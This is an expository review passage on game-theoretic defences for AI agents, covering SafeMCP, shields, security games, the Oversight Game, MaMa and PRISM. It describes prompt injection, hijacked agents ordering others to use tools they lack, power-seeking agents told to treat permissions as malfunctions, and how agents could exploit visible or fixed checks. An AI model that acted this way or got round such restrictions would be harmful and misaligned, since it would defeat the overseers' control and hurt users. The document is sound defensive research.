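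Reniers and Cai let the supervisor force some events to happen before an uncontrollable event can occur, and they prove that a least restrictive nonblocking supervisor exists in that setting too. For an AI agent, this would mean the defender can cancel a dangerous order, such as a pending deletion, that it couldn't stop by removing tools.

### Shields and predictive guardrails

The shields in the last section apply similar ideas to agents that learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes how to compute a shield by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent. The winning states are those from which the system can avoid failure whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is another winning state. By definition, each winning state has at least one such action, so the shield always leaves the agent something it can do, which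 is the property Proposition 1 was meant to provide.

The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, up to 1 litre flows out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve above 93 litres, since the tank could gain 6 litres before the agent can close it again. The designer needs only these ranges, not an exact model of the tank, and the guarantee holds for any learning method. But a rough model makes the shield more cautious, because it must forbid an action if any flow within the range could lead to an overflow.

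Pandya and colleagues extend this approach to language models. They measure how far a situation is from failure, such as the amount by which a customer's bank balance exceeds the monthly cost of living. They then score each situation by the lowest this margin would get if the agent did everything possible to avoid failure. The situation is safe if the score isn't negative. When the agent proposes an action that would make the score fall to zero or below, their guardrail replaces it with one from a fallback policy, which aims to keep the margin as large as possible.

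Nobody can compute these margins exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate them. The exact guarantee doesn't carry over to these estimates. Their formula also averages over possible futures. If an action leads to a future margin of 1 with probability 99% and −10 with probability 1%, the average is 0.89, which looks safe. Equation 1 would rule out this action because it could lead to an unsafe state.

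### A leader that doesn't have to predict the response

*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* describes a defender that has to predict the follower's response, like the leader in the first section's 2×2 game. It chooses the shape of a safe region for a physical system, such as an electricity grid, and an attacker sees the region before choosing what kinds of attack to prepare. The payoff is a safety margin, which the defender wants to be high. Suppose there are two regions and two attacks, with these invented margins:

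| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Region 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Region 2** | 0 | 2 |

If the defender could choose a region after seeing the attack, it would get at least 2. But it has to commit first, and the attacker then picks whichever attack is worse for the defender. Region 1 then gives the defender −1 and region 2 gives it 0, so it should choose region 2. The defender can't find this answer by solving the problem separately for each attack.

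Wang and colleagues' defender can solve its problem without solving the agent's, because neither equation 1 nor the repaired definition of S_unsafe contains the agent's Q-values. Once Φ* is fixed, the agent maximises its expected total discounted reward subject to aₜ ∈ Φ*(sₜ) at every step t.

This is a constrained optimisation problem with a single decision-maker. An engineer could delete the forbidden actions from the environment and describe the same behaviour without mentioning a leader. The constraint has to apply to future steps as well as the present one. If disabling the firewall is forbidden, an agent that logs in as administrator because it expects to disable it afterwards has overestimated the Q-value of logging in.

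The simplification still holds if the defender sets a fixed risk threshold for each step, because the defender can judge every action without knowing the agent's plans. It fails if the defender caps total risk and also wants to leave acceptable agents alone. In the example with two servers, whether the defender should allow the reckless action on server 1 depends on what the agent would do on server 2, so the leader again has to predict the follower.

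## What makes the game cooperative?

Wang and colleagues call their model a "Cooperative Stackelberg Power Game", but a Stackelberg game need not be cooperative. In the general definition that Petruzziello and colleagues use, the leader and the follower have separate payoffs, which may agree, conflict, or agree only in part. Researchers also use the word "cooperative" in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about whether an agent needs limits.

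### Three uses of the word

In the strictest sense, a game is cooperative when both players receive the same payoff, which is called a common-payoff or team game. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both swerve to their left or both to their right, and 0 if they choose differently and collide. If both choose at once, they may guess wrong. In one equilibrium, each driver flips a coin and gets 0.5 on average. If one driver visibly commits to a side, the other only has to match it, and both get 1. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026), which is about teams of learning agents, states the general result that, with identical rewards, an equilibrium with a leader gives the players at least as high a payoff as any equilibrium of the game where everyone moves at once.

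Cooperative game theory uses the word differently, to mean that players can make binding agreements. According to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), they form coalitions to maximise their joint payoff and often divide it by the Shapley value, which gives each player its average contribution. In the firewall example, disabling the firewall gives the pair 10 − 100 = −90 and opening the port gives them 8, so an agreement to open the port is worth 98. The Shapley value gives each of them half of that gain, which means the defender pays the agent 51. It is hard to see what such a payment would mean for a language model, or how anyone would hold the model to the contract. In Wang and colleagues' game, the defender sets the allowed set without any agreement from the agent.

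SafeMCP is cooperative only in a looser sense. The agent accepts the limits, doesn't try to get round them, and does the best it can for the user with the actions that remain. *CoNav-UAV* (2026), which has "cooperative" in its subtitle, uses the word about as loosely. It describes a leader that sends a follower through the air to a series of targets. They work on the same mission but have different payoffs. The leader receives one reward at the end, while the follower receives rewards at every step for approaching its current target and avoiding collisions.

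For their own game, Wang and colleagues cite *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), in which the two players receive the same reward in every round. SafeMCP therefore takes the label "cooperative" from a paper that uses it in the strict sense, but SafeMCP's equations don't fit that sense. Equation 1 leaves out the task, and equation 2 includes safety only by requiring the choice to come from the allowed set.

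The players in the firewall example don't share a payoff, since switching from the port to the firewall raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the defender's by 100. Their payoffs aren't directly opposed either, unlike those in the zero-sum game of *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*. If SafeMCP withheld the port as well and left only the report, the agent's payoff would fall by 5 and the defender's wouldn't change.

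### Why a shared payoff makes limits unnecessary

Now suppose that the agent's payoff does include the cost of the breach:

| Action | Task reward | Breach cost | Shared payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| disable firewall | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| open port | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| report | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent opens the port even if the defender allows everything, so the defender gains nothing by removing the firewall tool. If the defender removed the port by mistake, both players would lose 5.

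The same holds for any shared payoff u and any allowed set F, because F is a subset of A:

max u(a) over a in F ≤ max u(a) over a in A

An agent that shares the defender's payoff and is perfectly informed and perfectly rational needs no limits, because the best action in a smaller set can't be better than the best action in the full set. This is also true for long tasks, since an agent with every action available can carry out any plan that a restricted agent could.

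In the example of the drivers, whose payoffs were also identical, a leader helped because the leading driver acts on the road and the other has to adjust. SafeMCP's defender takes no action of its own in the task. It can only remove some of the agent's actions, so the two have nothing to coordinate.

The agent's payoff doesn't have to match the defender's exactly. Suppose the agent weights the defender's loss from a breach by a factor w. Disabling the firewall is then worth 10 − 100w to the agent, and opening the port is worth 8. The agent will open the port if w exceeds 0.02, which means it cares more than one fiftieth as much about the breach as the defender does. The agent has to care more if a breach is less likely. If disabling the firewall causes a breach only 1% of the time, the agent prefers the port only when w exceeds 2, so it would have to care more than twice as much as the defender.

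### What limits are for

Limits become useful when one of the argument's conditions fails. The agent may have a different payoff from the defender, it may make mistakes, or the defender may know something that the agent doesn't. The next table shows a score for each case, which is the task reward minus the loss from the breach.

| Agent | All actions allowed | Firewall tool removed |
|---|---|---|
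| Shares the payoff, informed, makes no mistakes | 8 | 8 |
| Cares only about the task | −90 | 8 |
| Shares the payoff but disables the firewall by mistake 5% of the time | 3.1 | 7.75 |
| Shares the payoff but believes the risk of a breach is 1% | −90 | 8 |

(In the third case, the agent files a report instead when it makes a mistake and the tool is missing.)

In the last case the agent means well, but it underestimates the risk. It compares 10 − 1 = 9 for disabling the firewall with 8 for the port, so it disables the firewall. A defender that knows the true risk could tell the agent. Because they share a payoff, the defender has no reason to lie, so the agent has no reason to doubt the warning. Removing the tool instead of warning the agent is worthwhile mainly when the warning is hard to put into words or the agent is likely to misread it. Removing a tool is less useful when the agent knows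 something the defender doesn't, since the defender may remove an action that only the agent knows is best.

Wang and colleagues appeal to all three reasons. They write that a wide choice of actions can turn small errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) into catastrophes. They also expect agents to seek power to carry out their instructions more fully. This is a difference in payoffs, but it requires no malice, only a reward that leaves out the harm. Finally, they point out that a defender on the server, in contrast to guardrails on the agent's side, can see all the tools and how the environment changes.

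The equations account only for the difference in payoffs between the defender and the agent. In equation 2, the agent always picks the best action, using the same transition probabilities as the defender. The model leaves out agents that make mistakes or know less than the defender, although they may be the most common kind.

The three sets of test tasks that Wang and colleagues use also depart from a shared payoff in different ways. In their own PowerSeeking Bench, the agent's standing instructions tell it to put results above safety. One prompt, for example, describes any permission that obstructs critical operations as a malfunction. ToolEmu, which they call "non-adversarial", tests risks from vague or misunderstood instructions, so an agent can fail there even when it means well. AgentHarm includes requests that are harmful in themselves. An agent that cooperates fully with a user who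 makes such requests is working against the defender, so the loose sense of "cooperative" has to assume a well-meaning user as well as a well-behaved agent.

### Safety first, task second

The defender in SafeMCP has no payoff of its own, but one can construct a payoff that would lead it to choose Φ*. Suppose the defender first checks whether an allowed set contains only actions with no chance of leading to an unsafe state. Among the sets that pass, it prefers the one in which the agent's best action has the highest Q-value. This ranking is lexicographic, meaning that no gain on the second criterion can make up for a failure on the first.

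If Φ* isn't empty, no other set ranks above it. Φ* contains all the actions that pass the safety criterion, so every set that passes is a subset of Φ*, and the best Q-value in a subset can't exceed the best Q-value in Φ*. The Q-values also depend on what the defender will allow later, but by the same reasoning, allowing all of Φ* in every later state gives the agent at least as good a future as allowing less.

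Any subset of Φ* that includes the agent's best action gives the same result as Φ*, which is why offering the port alone worked as well as offering the port and the report. If Φ* contains n actions and one of them is strictly best, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such subsets, or 512 when n is 10. Equation 1 gives the largest, which is the only one certain to include the best action when the defender doesn't know the Q-values.

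The defender could also use a weaker safety criterion that requires only the action the agent *chooses* to be safe. If disabling the firewall earned 7 instead of 10, the agent would still open the port, and the full set would rank as high as Φ*. But safety would then depend on predicting the agent's choice correctly, which equation 1 doesn't require.

A defender that strictly puts safety first accepts no risk of a breach, while one that weighs losses against gains accepts some risk however large the penalty. Raising the penalty for a breach from 100 to a million lowers the highest risk the second defender accepts from 2% to two in a million, but not to zero. An agent that shared the safety-first payoff and knew the risks would refuse the firewall tool by itself, so the limits would again have no effect.

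### When the leader has to learn the shared payoff

A shared payoff doesn't guarantee that the players will find the best outcome quickly. Zhao and colleagues study a leader that has to learn the payoff over many rounds. The follower already knows the payoff and always gives the best response for the current round. Their motivating example is a robot that learns to work with a human expert. They measure the leader's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with playing the best action from the start.

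In the easiest case, the leader can copy the follower. Imagine a robot that sets goods down somewhere, after which the expert carries them to the right place. A simple version gives both players the reward

θ · a + θ · b

where θ is an unknown direction, the players choose directions a and b, and the dot product is larger the more closely two directions agree. The expert chooses b = θ whatever the robot does. If the robot sees that choice clearly, it needs a single observation. Even if it sees the choice with some random error, its regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to about (log T)². If it can see the rewards but not the expert's choices, the growth is in proportion to √T.

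In the hardest case, the expert's skill prevents the leader from learning. Zhao and colleagues describe a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively. Nearby drivers brake or swerve, no collision occurs, and the car has no evidence that it did anything wrong. In their mathematical version, the reward is

(1 − b)(θ · a) + b(1 − Δ)

The follower chooses b between 0 and 1, and Δ is a constant between 0 and 1. When the leader's choice is poor, the follower sets b to 1, which keeps the reward at 1 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the leader receives 0.9 unless its direction is within about 26 degrees of θ. In two dimensions, about a seventh of all directions are that close. In 20 dimensions, fewer than one in ten million are, and every miss produces the same reward and the same response, so the leader can't tell whether it is getting closer to θ. The number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the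 number of dimensions, which Zhao and colleagues call the "curse of expertise". If the leader chose b instead of the follower, standard methods could solve the problem efficiently.

How long the leader takes to learn θ also depends on how it explores. Zhao and colleagues construct a variant where playing a = 0, which amounts to doing nothing, leads the follower to reveal θ in a single round. Standard "optimistic" algorithms only try actions that could still turn out to be the best. They never play a = 0, because it is clearly not the best action, so they face the exponential search.

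These results don't transfer directly to SafeMCP, because Zhao and colleagues' follower is the expert, whereas SafeMCP's defender is supposed to foresee consequences that the agent misses. The defender also has to learn which actions are dangerous rather than which ones earn a high reward. But a similar problem could arise if a defender learned only from records of a careful agent, because such an agent would rarely let a dangerous tool do any damage, and the records would contain little evidence of the danger. Wang and colleagues alter harmless recordings to create dangerous ones, which gives their defender examples that a careful agent would not have produced.

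### The Oversight Game

Some games fall between a fully shared payoff and unrelated ones. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for a condition under which an agent can safely decide for itself when to act alone. In their model, a fixed, already trained agent proposes an action at each step. A second layer, the AI player, chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while a human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case the human's side can replace the action or shut the system down. Because the players move simultaneously, this is not a Stackelberg game, but the same question arises about its payoffs.

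The condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. Let V_AI and V_H be the total discounted rewards that the AI and the human expect. There must be a single function Ψ of both players' policies, called the potential, such that whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's own value changes by exactly as much as Ψ. (Overman and Bayati write the potential as Φ, which here already means the allowed set.) The two values then split as follows:

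V_AI = Ψ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Ψ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

Each U depends only on the other player's policy. A common-payoff game is the special case where Ψ is the shared value and both U terms are zero.

Overman and Bayati also need to assume that U_H doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state, which they call the ask-burden assumption. They then prove that if such a switch benefits the AI, it can't harm the human. Suppose the switch raises the AI's value by 2. The human's policy hasn't changed, so U_AI hasn't either, and Ψ must have risen by 2. The human's value rises by the same 2, plus any increase in U_H.

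The potential condition does little of this work by itself. Suppose playing gives the AI 1 and costs the human 5, whatever the human does. A potential that equals 1 when the AI plays and 0 when it asks satisfies the definition, yet the AI gains at the human's expense. The ask-burden assumption is what excludes this case. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

change in U_H = human's gain from the switch − AI's gain from the switch

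The assumption requires the human to gain at least as much from the switch as the AI does. The theorem follows immediately from this assumption. The potential condition does make the assumption easier to check, because U_H doesn't depend on the human's policy. It also means that players who each improve their own policy separately will approach an equilibrium.

The firewall agent fails this test. If playing means disabling the firewall, and asking leads the human to substitute the port, then playing raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the human's by 98, from 8 to −90. The theorem therefore gives no protection in SafeMCP's main example.

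Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as a specification for the designer. Their main way to meet it is to give both players the same reward, which deducts a penalty λ for each unsafe action, c_ask each time the AI asks and c_over each time the human oversees. This reward doesn't include the task, so the designer doesn't need to know the underlying agent's objective. A separate result shows that if each correction lowers expected task reward by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

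The penalty also has to be large enough to make safety worthwhile. Overman and Bayati assume that any policy that isn't perfectly safe has at least some fixed probability η of an unsafe action, and they conclude that the best policy is safe whenever

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

The smaller η is, the larger the penalty must be, for the same reason that no fixed breach cost could replace the strict ranking of safety over the task. But this threshold can be too low, because the proof counts the penalty at full value however late it comes, while the players' payoffs discount later penalties. Suppose asking and overseeing each cost 0.1, and γ is 0.99. If the AI asks and the human oversees at the start, nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, an unsafe action is certain 500 steps later. For players who don't randomise, η is 1 and the formula requires a penalty above 20. A penalty of 21, discounted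 over 500 steps, is worth about 0.14. Asking and overseeing together cost 0.2, so the unsafe policy scores higher. The penalty would have to exceed about 30 to prevent this, and a longer delay would raise that figure.

If the payoffs match only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate. When each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can reduce the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Over a long task, with γ at 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4, and a mismatch of 0.1 allows up to 40.

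Overman and Bayati need these conditions because the human in their game cannot override an AI that chooses to play. They left out an override to isolate the incentives that would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. SafeMCP's defender can refuse a call whether or not the agent has asked for help, so it can prevent the breach without these conditions if its allowed set is exact.

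## What changes when the agent is treated as an adversary?

The cooperative model has the agent do the best it can for the user with the actions it has left. An adversarial model assumes that the agent does as much damage as those actions allow. Let D(a) be the damage from action a, meaning the loss from any breach minus the value of the work done for the user. The defender then solves

min over F ⊆ A of [max over a in F of D(a)]

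where F is any allowed set with at least one action. For each set, the defender finds the most damaging action, and it then picks the set whose most damaging action does the least harm. Game theorists call this a min-max problem, and the game is zero-sum.

When the two players shared a payoff, removing an action could never help. Against a hostile agent, adding one can never help. If F is part of a larger set F′, then

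max D(a) over a in F ≤ max D(a) over a in F′

### The firewall example with a hostile agent

The damage is 100 − 10 = 90 for disabling the firewall, −8 for opening the port and −3 for reporting the obstacle. The table shows these figures with the sign reversed, as the combined score of the user and the defender.

| Allowed set | Agent that cares only about the task | Score | Hostile agent | Score |
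|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three actions | disable firewall | −90 | disable firewall | −90 |
| open port, report (Φ*) | open port | 8 | report | 3 |
| open port | open port | 8 | open port | 8 |
| report | report | 3 | report | 3 |

Under Φ*, the hostile agent can't cause a breach, because equation 1 doesn't depend on the agent's goals. But the agent reports the obstacle instead of opening the port, so the user gets 3 instead of 8.

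The min-max solution is to offer the port alone, which forces a hostile agent to do the job only if the agent has to act. A language model can stop calling tools and announce that it has finished, which scores 0 under every set in the table. A defender can therefore make a hostile agent harmless by removing actions, but can't force it to do the job.

If D counted only the breach, opening the port and reporting would both score zero. As in any zero-sum game, the defender wouldn't care which of the tied actions the agent picked, but the user still would.

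A defender that only minimises damage may leave the agent with no useful actions, so adversarial models for AI agents also need to account for task performance, for example with a quality score or a minimum success rate.

### Removing steps from an attacker's plan

Researchers studied how to restrict a hostile planner long before language models had tools. *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) considers a leader that can destroy or lengthen a limited number of links in a network. The follower then takes the shortest remaining route, which the leader wants to be as long as possible.

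Suppose an intruder has three routes from a stolen laptop to a database. Two go through the same file server and take 4 and 5 hours, while the third goes through a backup system and takes 9. If the defender cuts the first link of the 4-hour route, the intruder switches to the 5-hour one. If the defender instead cuts the link between the file server and the database, only the 9-hour route is left. To find the better cut, the defender has to work out how the intruder would respond to each.

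Letchford and Vorobeychik (2013), in *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, apply the idea to sequences of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. Logging in to a machine, for example, may require network access and a password, and it lets the attacker read files. The defender chooses a set S of countermeasures, such as software patches, which remove actions or change the starting situation. The attacker then finds its best remaining plan, π(S). As Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018), in *Plan Interdiction Games*, write the problem, the defender maximises

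V(S; π(S)) − c(S)

where V is the defender's payoff once the attacker has carried out its plan and c(S) is the cost of the countermeasures. Listing every possible plan would take too long. Letchford and Vorobeychik's method instead adds plans one at a time, using planning software to find a good attack that gets round the current defence.

Because countermeasures cost money, the best defence may leave an attack open. In one of Vorobeychik and Pritchard's examples, the attacker can still reach a low-stakes target because closing every route would cost more than the attack. Equation 1 includes no such cost. In their model, the defender has to predict the attacker's response because paying for a patch achieves little if the attacker has an equally good plan that avoids it.

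*Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) comes closest to the agent problem. A defender blocks some of the actions in a Markov decision process, and the attacker replans optimally with the rest. This is almost the cooperative game with a follower rewarded for doing harm. As in supervisory control, the number of states grows too quickly to list them all, so the paper uses a compact approximation of the attacker's future rewards.

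### When to inspect at random

A defender that can't remove every dangerous action may still be able to inspect some of them. Korzhyk and colleagues define a *security game* as one in which an attacker picks a target and a defender spreads limited resources, such as police patrols, across the targets. The defender commits to a probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the patrols will be on a given day.

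Suppose a human reviewer has time to check only one kind of tool call during each task. An attack through the payment tool would cost 60, through email 30, and through the file tool 20. The reviewer stops any attack on the kind of call being checked. If the reviewer always checks payments, the attacker uses email and the loss is 30, which is the best that any fixed choice can achieve. But the reviewer could check payments two thirds of the time and email one third of the time:

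| Attack through | Chance of no check | Loss if missed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| payments | 1/3 | 60 | 20 |
| email | 2/3 | 30 | 20 |
| files | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The expected loss falls to 20 whatever the attacker does. It can't go lower, because the reviewer would then have to check the file tool sometimes, leaving less time for the other two.

If the defender could remove all three tools without harming the task, the loss would be zero. Randomising couldn't improve on that, since sometimes leaving a dangerous tool in place would only add risk. Equation 1 describes this situation.

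Randomising also fails if the attacker sees the result of the draw before it acts. Suppose the defender withholds the payment tool in two thirds of tasks and the email tool in the rest. A hostile agent can read the tool list before acting, so it uses whichever of the two is left. The expected loss is (2/3 × 30) + (1/3 × 60) = 40, which is worse than the loss of 30 from always withholding payments. Random checks therefore suit blocking, where the agent has to commit to a call before it learns whether that call will be checked.

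The defender may not know how much the attacker has observed. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this often doesn't matter. If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best Stackelberg strategy is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once. This result can fail when the attacker can strike several targets, and it failed in a fairly large share of such games in their experiments. An agent that makes dozens of calls in one task looks more like an attacker who can strike several targets.

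In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games to oversee AI throughout its development and use. Auditors would check some of the human feedback used for training, evaluators would divide their time between fields such as medicine and coding, and companies would decide which model to trust with which task. The audits should be partly random, because people who corrupt training data could learn to avoid a fixed pattern of checks. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that poisoning 1–5% of the preference data is enough to shift a model's outputs.

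Their paper sets out a research agenda and gives no experimental results. They acknowledge that the hardest step is putting numbers on the payoffs. In the reviewer example, the right probabilities depend on knowing that a payment attack does twice as much harm as an email attack, and nobody has comparable figures for most failures of AI systems.

### Attacking one agent in a team

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, study systems in which several language-model agents work together. The leader designs the system by choosing the agents and their instructions, the tools, and which agents can talk to each other. The follower then rewrites the instructions of a fixed number of agents, usually one, to make the system as unsafe as possible. The leader maximises

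q(system without attack) + η × s(system under attack)

where q scores the quality of the work, s scores safety, and η sets how much safety counts. The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker cares only about s.

Language models play both sides. One proposes a design and another tries 25 attacks on it. The designer sees the five strongest attacks, revises the system, and the cycle repeats. A third model judges safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. Nöther and colleagues began with systems that already limited each agent's tools. These were the average safety scores in four of their six test environments, with Qwen3 as the attacker and Llama 3.3 running the agents:

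| Environment | Starting system, no attack | Starting system, attacked | MaMa's system, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The attacks on the starting systems included sending large sums of money and deleting every file on the user's device. Limiting each agent's tools didn't prevent this, partly because a compromised planner can order other agents to use tools it lacks. The improved designs often require three agents for one action, one to request it, one to draft it and one to approve it. An allowed set for a team therefore has to account for what its members can get each other to do.

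When Nöther and colleagues designed for three compromised agents instead of one, the personal assistant's quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5. They report that designing for more compromised agents improves safety, but their safety scores are mixed, rising slightly in travel planning and falling from 4.6 to 4.0 in code generation.

The attacker in these tests is also weaker than the one in the equations. A true best response is the most damaging attack possible, but a language model with 25 attempts finds only some of the possible attacks. A better attacker could therefore lower the scores in the last column, so they don't guarantee a minimum level of safety as a solution to the min-max problem would.

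### PRISM: limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

An outsider can also take over an agent without rewriting its instructions. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker puts new instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them.

One defence is to find and repair the weaknesses that such texts exploit. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how long this takes. If there are N possible attacks and each round of testing finds each unrepaired attack with probability at least ε, the chance that some attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and ε at 1%, this bound falls below 1% after about 1,150 rounds, provided that the repairs work and later updates don't undo them. If longer conversations keep making new attacks possible, the defender eventually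 repairs each one, but there may never be a time when none are left. In their model, the defender can still win by deterrence, because searching uses the attacker's resources and the attacker gives up when the expected gain is too small.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, accept that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Their attacker controls at least one source that the agent reads and can change the agent's goal, but can't alter the model, the surrounding software or the standing instructions. The agent can't call a tool that the defender hasn't granted, even if someone persuades it to try.

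The defender chooses a *mask*, m, which gives each tool a 1 (allowed) or a 0 (not allowed). The defender fixes the mask before the session starts, while SafeMCP changes the allowed set after each call. To find out which tools a task needs, PRISM runs the task in a resettable test environment with some tools missing. In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. It succeeded 93% of the time with all 47 tools and 5% of the time without the tool for reading files, so PRISM keeps that tool. Removing the tool that runs commands made no clear difference, even though agents with full access used it in 31% of runs.

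PRISM can't test every combination of tools, so it trains a model on these runs to predict whether a task will succeed under a given mask. It then groups similar tasks into roles, with one mask per role, and uses each new task's description to assign it to a role. When the assignment is uncertain, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

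### Blast radius

Two masks of the same size can leave an attacker with very different opportunities. To measure the difference, PRISM draws a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. Some arrows come from matching data types in the tools' published descriptions. Others come from recorded runs in which a value such as a password appeared in one tool's output and then in a later tool's input.

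Let H be the set of high-risk tools, which can send data out or make changes that nobody can reverse. Reach(e, m) is the set of tools that the attacker can reach by entering at tool e and following arrows between allowed tools. The *blast radius* is the share of high-risk tools in that set:

BR(m, e) = |Reach(e, m) ∩ H| / |H|

The vertical bars count the tools in a set. PRISM looks for the mask

m* = arg min over m in M_ε of [max over allowed e of BR(m, e)]

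where M_ε contains the masks whose predicted success rate is at least 1 − ε. The attacker picks the entry tool that reaches the most, and the defender picks the mask that makes this maximum as small as possible while the agent can still do its work.

In an invented example, an agent has four tools. read_log is low-risk, while run_command, create_ticket and send_email are high-risk. Text from read_log or run_command can go into a ticket or an email, and there are no other flows between tools. The agent's task is to find an error in the logs and file a ticket, and it can read the logs with either read_log or run_command.

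| Allowed tools | Can do the task? | High-risk tools reached from the worst entry | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | yes | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| read_log, create_ticket, send_email | yes | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| run_command, create_ticket | yes | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| read_log, create_ticket | yes | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| read_log | no | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The third and fourth masks each allow two tools and let the agent complete the task, but one has twice the blast radius of the other. Without the success requirement, the defender would choose the last mask, which prevents all harm but doesn't let the agent complete the task. The requirement raises the smallest possible blast radius to 33%, because the task needs create_ticket, which an attacker could still use to file false tickets.

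The formula has two weaknesses. It gives every high-risk tool the same weight, so filing a ticket counts as much as running any command on the machine. It also covers one entry tool at a time. If the mask allowed only create_ticket and send_email, the blast radius would be 33% because no arrow connects them, but an attacker could still inject an instruction to call both.

Checking every entry tool for one mask is quick, but there are far too many masks to check. PRISM uses a neural network to build masks one tool at a time, favouring those with high predicted success, a small blast radius and few tools. It produces several good masks with different tools, so an administrator can choose the one that suits the organisation.

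### What PRISM achieved

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks with 160 tools from three public benchmarks, AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results over four language models. They also compared it with other defences, including Progent, which enforces written rules about what an agent may do.

| Method | Task success | Blast radius |
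|---|---|---|
| All tools allowed | 79.4% | 100% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 33.8% |
| PRISM without the game layer | 77.8% | 27.3% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the average number of available tools from 45.7 to 9.9. Task success fell by 1.2 percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. As the third row shows, removing the part of the method that anticipates the attacker hardly changed task success but raised the blast radius from 15.9% to 27.3%. The comparison with Progent is less reliable, because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's rules themselves from its documentation.

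The success requirement is fairly loose. Even with every tool available, agents failed about a fifth of the tasks, so few masks could meet a target much above 80%. As Luo and colleagues raised the permitted failure rate ε from 22% to 38%, task success fell from 79.1% to 76.4% and the blast radius fell from 21.8% to 14.2%.

Since blast radius is PRISM's own measure, a test with actual injections is more informative. In AgentDojo's 486 injection cases, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time (about 283 cases) with all tools allowed, 20.5% with Progent, and 6.1% (about 30 cases) with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the task itself required a tool that can change data, such as create_ticket in the example.

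However, these injections came with the benchmark, so nobody wrote them to exploit PRISM's masks. The follower in the equations sees the mask and picks the best attack against it. A real attacker who knew that an agent could file tickets would write an injection that used tickets, and the 6.1% figure doesn't show how often that would work.

The graph also misses some paths. Luo and colleagues compared its predictions with the tools an attacker could actually reach for 200 combinations of mask and entry tool. The graph included 93.8% of the reachable tools and, on average, 0.7 tools that were not reachable. In seven cases it missed a path because the agent had passed on a credential in ordinary language, for example by rewording it in a summary, which left no matching value to detect. All the tests ran in simulated environments, where tools return a narrower range of results than real ones.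 The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. A more capable agent might manage with fewer tools, but it might also find more paths that the graph misses.

### Who the adversary is

In the firewall example, the agent itself was hostile, but most of the other models assume an outside attacker and differ in what that attacker controls. In Petruzziello and colleagues' model, the attacker can set the hijacked drone's course but can't switch off its built-in collision avoidance, so nearby drones can steer it by moving close to it. In *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the attacker can be a malicious user or an outsider who tampers with documents and tool results. The attacker can distort the controller's input at each turn but can't directly overwrite its record of checked information.

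| Model | Adversary | What it controls | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile firewall agent | the agent | its choice of action | the allowed set |
| Vorobeychik and Pritchard | an intruder | its plan of attack | the countermeasures |
| Kim and colleagues (training data) | dishonest contributors | some of the feedback | the audit policy |
| Nöther and colleagues | an attacker inside the system | some agents' instructions | the tools and who can talk to whom |
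| Luo and colleagues | an outsider | text that the agent reads | the mask |
| Petruzziello and colleagues | a hijacker | the drone's course | collision avoidance |

In every row, the defence depends on the last column. If an attacker could edit PRISM's mask, a small blast radius would offer no protection.

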